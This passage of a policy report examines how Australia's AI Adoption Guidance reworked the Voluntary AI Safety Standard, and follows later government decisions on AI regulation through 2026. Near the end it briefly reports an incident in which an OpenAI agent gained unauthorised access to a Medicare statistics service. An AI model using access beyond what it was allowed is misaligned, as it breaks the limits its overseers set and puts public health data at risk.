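The Centre kept the third item nearly word for word as clause 2.2.1 of the Guidance. It moved the text on the person in charge to practice 1, where complaints are one of several listed responsibilities. It also kept the text on reviewing complaints, with little change, as clause 2.3.2.

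The first two items are weaker. Under the Standard, organisations were meant to let affected people understand "how and for what purpose" the organisation was using AI. The nearest equivalent in the Guidance is a policy on when and how the organisation will inform people about its AI, which doesn't explicitly mention purpose. The bank also no longer has to make challenges part of its risk process. It now has the related but narrower task of monitoring its complaints system for signs of wider problems.

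Some of the additions are stronger. The developer of the lending system should now build in ways for people to "understand, challenge and appeal" its decisions, and should consider how to tell the bank about users' challenges. Under a clause the Centre moved from guardrail 4, staff who review complaints should be able to start a redress process where the organisation is obliged to provide one. Foundations includes complaint channels among the first steps for even a small business, which should also be able to put things right. However, the strength of those channels "should match how serious the impact is".

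The applicant therefore loses little in practice and might gain something if the developer follows the advice. The main loss is that challenging AI is less prominent. It had its own guardrail in the Standard, but an executive who reads only the six headings of the Guidance will not see it.

### Checking the official account

The department says it condensed ten guardrails into six practices, removed redundant language, and expanded the audience to include developers. It also says that Implementation practices incorporates "all VAISS practices", meaning those of the Standard.

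The Guidance is shorter, with 74 numbered clauses compared with the Standard's 116, a reduction of more than a third. Some of the reduction comes from combining several old clauses into one new clause with a lettered list, but the Standard also had repetition to remove. For example, guardrails 1 and 5 both included assigning accountability for AI systems.

The rewrite also dropped some detail that was not redundant, so the claim to have incorporated every practice is true of the subjects but not of all the detail. The Standard asked for test criteria that were "specific, objective and verifiable", with thresholds and a written justification for each, and these requirements produced the 90 per cent targets in its SafeZone example. The Guidance asks only for "clear acceptance criteria" that reflect the intended use and the risks. The Standard also asked for monitoring logs that an auditor could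 check, and the conversion table maps that clause to the missing passage on record keeping.

It is also odd that the Centre dropped the boxes of procurement advice that had accompanied at least seven of the guardrails, since businesses had asked for more help with buying AI. Some of the advice survives in scattered clauses, such as one on requesting test results from suppliers.

The claim about developers is better supported. The Standard asked developers to share information with deployers and included one clause for organisations that built their own systems, but had little else for developers. The Guidance labels 12 whole clauses for developers, along with a single item in each of three others. In its most significant addition, it asks developers of general-purpose AI to run more extensive safety tests as their models become more capable. Examples include testing whether a model could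 help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. This is much closer to the concerns of frontier AI companies than anything in the Standard.

Sources agree less about whether the Guidance replaced the Standard. Bloch, Guyot and Griffith (2025) wrote in *Governance doesn't stand still*, an article for the law firm Allens, that it "updates (and replaces)" the Standard. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources instead uses the word "evolves" and has kept the Standard online. The lawyers' description is more useful to a company choosing which text to follow.

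The change of name from "safety standard" to "guidance for adoption" probably came late. A note in the new definitions still refers to "this standard" when it explains that "AI users" means organisations. The Centre can't have just copied the note from the Standard, whose definition of an AI user included individuals, so whoever wrote it apparently still thought of the document as version two of the Standard. If so, the new name dates from Hickin's time as director, though he may not have chosen it.

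The new name also fits a change in the advice on risk. The Standard warned organisations not to use the potential benefits of AI to "overlook the risks and potential harms". Implementation practices omits that warning, and clause 3.2.3 instead tells organisations to consider "the consequence of not deploying the AI system" when they assess its risks. This is reasonable advice, since refusing to use a good medical system could also harm people. But it gives companies that want to deploy a system another argument for doing so, and the department does not list this change among its three.

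## Who has been responsible for the guidance since December 2025

On 2 December 2025, six weeks after the Centre released the Guidance, the government included it in national policy through the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025) (the Plan). Ayres and Charlton wrote the Plan's foreword. Its three goals are to capture the economic opportunities of AI, spread the benefits, and keep Australians safe.

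The Guidance appears under two of these goals. In the chapter on spreading the benefits, the government lists it among several aids for businesses adopting AI and points to its editable policy templates. In the safety chapter, it presents the six practices as a way to build safety, transparency and ethical conduct into AI. The government calls the Centre its "lead body supporting industry to unlock the economic benefits of AI", which is close to the commercial purpose the Centre started with in 2021.

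The government also decided to bring AI Adopt, the $17 million programme that helps small and medium-sized businesses use AI, into the Centre's remit. It promised an online platform where the Centre would gather guidance, training and examples, with new tools based on the six practices. By then the Centre had also published a voluntary guide to labels, watermarks and metadata for AI-generated content, apparently the one that the Guidance had called "forthcoming".

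### Existing law instead of mandatory guardrails

The Standard was partly a preview of mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. In the Plan's safety chapter, the government does not mention those guardrails. It says that established laws will "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks, and that each regulator will stay responsible for its own field. Startup Daily took this as a decision not to adopt the guardrails, which is the most plausible interpretation.

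The government's main reason was that most Australian law is technology-neutral and so already applies to AI. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources cites a Treasury review, which found that consumers have the same protections for AI products as for traditional ones and that the rules needed only minor clarification. The government also thought that regulators knew their sectors best and that it could respond faster with targeted laws as harms emerged. Its examples included criminal penalties for non-consensual deepfakes and possible restrictions on "nudify" apps. Businesses had said they were unsure who was liable when AI went wrong, and the government proposed to explain how current law applied to them.

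This argument works better for some problems than for others. If a bank's AI system rejects loan applicants because of their race, discrimination law already covers it. But general consumer and discrimination law mostly doesn't require organisations to test high-risk systems, keep records and have the systems assessed whether or not anyone has complained, as the mandatory guardrails would have. Santow had wanted a commitment to legislate by 2025 at the latest. The Plan came out four weeks before the end of 2025 without one.

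David Pocock, an independent senator, told a Senate hearing that there were "huge, huge potential downsides to letting AI rip". He accused the government of repeating "industry lines". Ayres denied that the approach was light-touch, saying that existing laws applied and regulators enforced them. The government also said it would "not hesitate to intervene" if broader harms called for more regulation.

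For companies, the decision removed one of the original reasons to follow the voluntary text: preparing for a coming law. The Centre had already replaced the headings that matched the proposed mandatory guardrails with six of its own. Businesses had asked for a shorter text, so the change does not prove that Hickin's team knew in October that the mandatory guardrails would not go ahead.

### The abandoned advisory body

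The government dropped a second plan from 2024 at about the same time. It had set aside money in that year's budget for a permanent AI advisory body to continue the Temporary AI Expert Group's work, with independent advice from industry, academia and civil society. In a written answer to Jane Hume, a Liberal senator, the department said appointments to the body "will not proceed". Startup Daily reported on 11 December that, according to a spokesperson for Ayres, "a more dynamic and responsible approach" had replaced it.

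The department said it would rely on "existing mechanisms and targeted consultations", together with a new Australian AI Safety Institute. The institute's staff would provide technical advice, and ministers would consult outside experts when needed. Officials choose whom to ask and when. A standing body with a fixed membership would have made it easier for the public to see who was advising the government. The Centre's consultation on the Guidance also lacked this transparency, since the Centre never named most of the 160 organisations that took part.

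Alex Hawke, the opposition's industry spokesman, called the decision "a kick in the teeth for the Australian business community" and accused Ayres of pushing for unions to co-design AI systems instead. The second complaint had some basis, since the government promises "meaningful consultation and co-design with workers" in the Plan, but his remark about Ayres helping "his union mates" was just a political attack. Pocock, by contrast, wanted ministers to listen more to independent researchers and civil society. A permanent body could have included these groups as well as business.

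### The officials in June 2026

The clearest record of who was in charge in 2026 is the attendance list for a budget hearing on 2 June, in the Senate Economics Legislation Committee's *Proof Committee Hansard* (2026):

| Post | Holder |
|---|---|
| Minister for Industry and Innovation, and Minister for Science | Tim Ayres |
| Acting secretary of the department | Julia Pickworth |
| Acting deputy secretary, science and technology | Simon Writer |
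| Executive director of the Centre | Lee Hickin |
| Deputy executive director of the Centre | Brett Szmajda |

Pickworth was standing in for Meghan Quinn, who had still been secretary in February. The committee's list does not show whether Quinn had left or was only away. Hickin is the only one of the four officials whom any source directly links to the Guidance.

The Centre is listed separately from the Technology and Digital Policy division, though both are in Writer's part of the department. This suggests that Hickin's staff advise businesses while other officials work on AI policy.

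Few of the officials from the Standard's early days still worked in the area. Two general managers were listed under the technology division in February 2024. One, Lucas Rutherford, had moved to a taskforce on the Whyalla steelworks. The other was presumably the Daniel Quinn who was running the gas branch.

Ayres still held the industry and science portfolios on 15 July 2026, when he issued a joint announcement with Albanese and Charlton. The June hearing is the latest dated evidence of Hickin's and Szmajda's roles. The National AI Centre also names Hickin as executive director in an undated description of its work.

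### The reissue on ai.gov.au

The promised platform, ai.gov.au, was open by 7 May 2026, when Hickin (2026) welcomed visitors to it in *A new front door for AI in Australia*. He wrote that one of the biggest obstacles for many people was not knowing how much governance they needed to address their concerns about AI, and that others struggled to work out which capabilities were worth paying for.

Hickin gave the Centre and the site two aims: to give Australians clarity and confidence in managing AI's risks and using its opportunities, and to filter a "confusing – and often conflicting" mass of advice down to something people could use. The government had given the Centre almost the same task in January 2024, and the Centre had since added two documents of its own to that advice.

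He thanked the Safe AI Adoption Model consortium, a project funded through AI Adopt, for insights and content that had played "a significant role" in shaping the platform. That is good evidence that the consortium contributed to the website, but not that it changed the Guidance.

The Centre seems to have changed very little in the shorter version, Foundations. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources presents it on the new site with the same six practices and 30 actions. Foundations is for teams that are new to AI governance or use AI in low-risk ways. The longer version is for organisations with high-risk uses, including small ones.

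The department explains the difference with examples. A company that uses an AI tool to draft marketing emails faces different risks from one that uses the same tool to assess job applications. A chatbot that answers simple questions while a staff member watches is low-risk, but the risks grow if it runs all night without supervision and takes on harder questions. A business therefore has to assess each use separately and may need both versions.

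### The Centre and the AI Safety Institute

The AI Safety Institute and the National AI Centre belong to the same department but do different jobs. The Centre describes its focus as "practical uptake", which means taking organisations from curiosity about AI to experiments and then to useful applications. The institute's job is to monitor and test AI systems and to share what it learns about their capabilities, risks and harms.

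The Department of Industry, Science and Resources divides the institute's subject into "upstream" risks, which come from what a model can do and how its developer built and trained it, and "downstream" harms, which are the effects on people once someone uses the system. A retailer wanting advice on introducing a chatbot would go to the Centre, while the institute would study whether the model behind the chatbot could help someone carry out a cyberattack. If the chatbot misled customers, the consumer regulator would handle the case, perhaps with technical advice from the institute, which has no regulatory powers.

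Dudley-Nicholson reports in *AI on a budget* that the government appointed Kate Conroy, who had led AI work at the Royal Australian Air Force, as the institute's general manager for AI governance. Pocock objected that the government had not announced the appointment publicly. Conroy's title is a departmental manager's rather than a chief executive's, and her exact authority over the institute is unclear.

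Pocock also criticised the institute's budget of $29.9 million over four years, or about $7.5 million a year, compared with $120 million a year for its British counterpart. Ayres called it a "substantial investment" and expected the institute to grow stronger over time. Canada's institute has a budget much closer to Australia's, at $50 million over five years.

The government expects the Centre and the institute to collaborate, and an obvious area is testing for dangerous capabilities. In the Guidance, the Centre asks developers of general-purpose AI to do this testing, and the institute should soon have more expertise in it than the Centre. But the Plan gives the institute no specific role in revising the Guidance.

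### The Office of AI

In April 2026 the industry department was still coordinating AI policy across the government. It prepared the government's response to a Senate inquiry on AI, in consultation with other departments (Australian Government, 2026). Three months later, Albanese moved part of the coordinating work closer to himself.

He set up the Office of AI in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet on 15 July 2026. By 23 July, Fergus Hanson was its head and Peter Good was an assistant secretary, according to the department's *PM&C Organisation Chart* (2026).

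The Office's main job is to design the "Australian Standards for AI" and get them into law. Despite the name, these have little in common with the Voluntary AI Safety Standard. Albanese, Ayres and Charlton wrote in *AI in Australia's interests* that the law would make large data centres guarantee funding for the new electricity they need, pay their full share of the cost of joining the grid, and use water as efficiently as possible. The government also promised artists and journalists control over the use of their work to train AI. It expected to legislate early in 2027.

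In *Prime Minister announces national AI regulation*, the law firm Gadens described the announcement as a significant shift from sector-by-sector responses to a single national framework. That is true of data centres and AI training, but less true of the subjects in the Guidance, such as testing a recruitment system before use or letting customers challenge its decisions, because the ministers did not include these among the new obligations.

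There is no evidence that the Office has taken over the Centre or the Guidance. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* describes the Office as a coordinating body that works with Ayres, Charlton and the industry department, and does not mention the Centre or the Guidance. The Centre still describes itself as part of the industry department. Hanson is therefore responsible for preparing new law, and Hickin remains the official most directly responsible for the voluntary advice.

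### Mandatory rules for frontier developers

The government returned to mandatory safeguards less than a year after the Plan, though for a different group of companies. On 10 November 2026, Albanese announced new duties for AI companies operating in Australia and a new AI safety regulator (The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards*, 2026). According to White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, the government was responding to an incident in June, when an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics service for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

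The duties would apply to developers of frontier AI, the most advanced models. As White describes the proposal, they would have to assess risks, secure their systems during development and deployment, allow third parties to evaluate their models, and report incidents to the government. The abandoned guardrails proposed in 2024 also covered risk management, testing and outside assessment, but they would have applied to ordinary companies that used AI in high-risk settings, including recruitment. A bank that buys a lending system would not be a frontier developer, so the Guidance would remain voluntary for the bank.

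The overlap is greater for the few companies that build frontier models. If the new duties became law, the Centre would probably have to revise its advice to these companies on safety testing.
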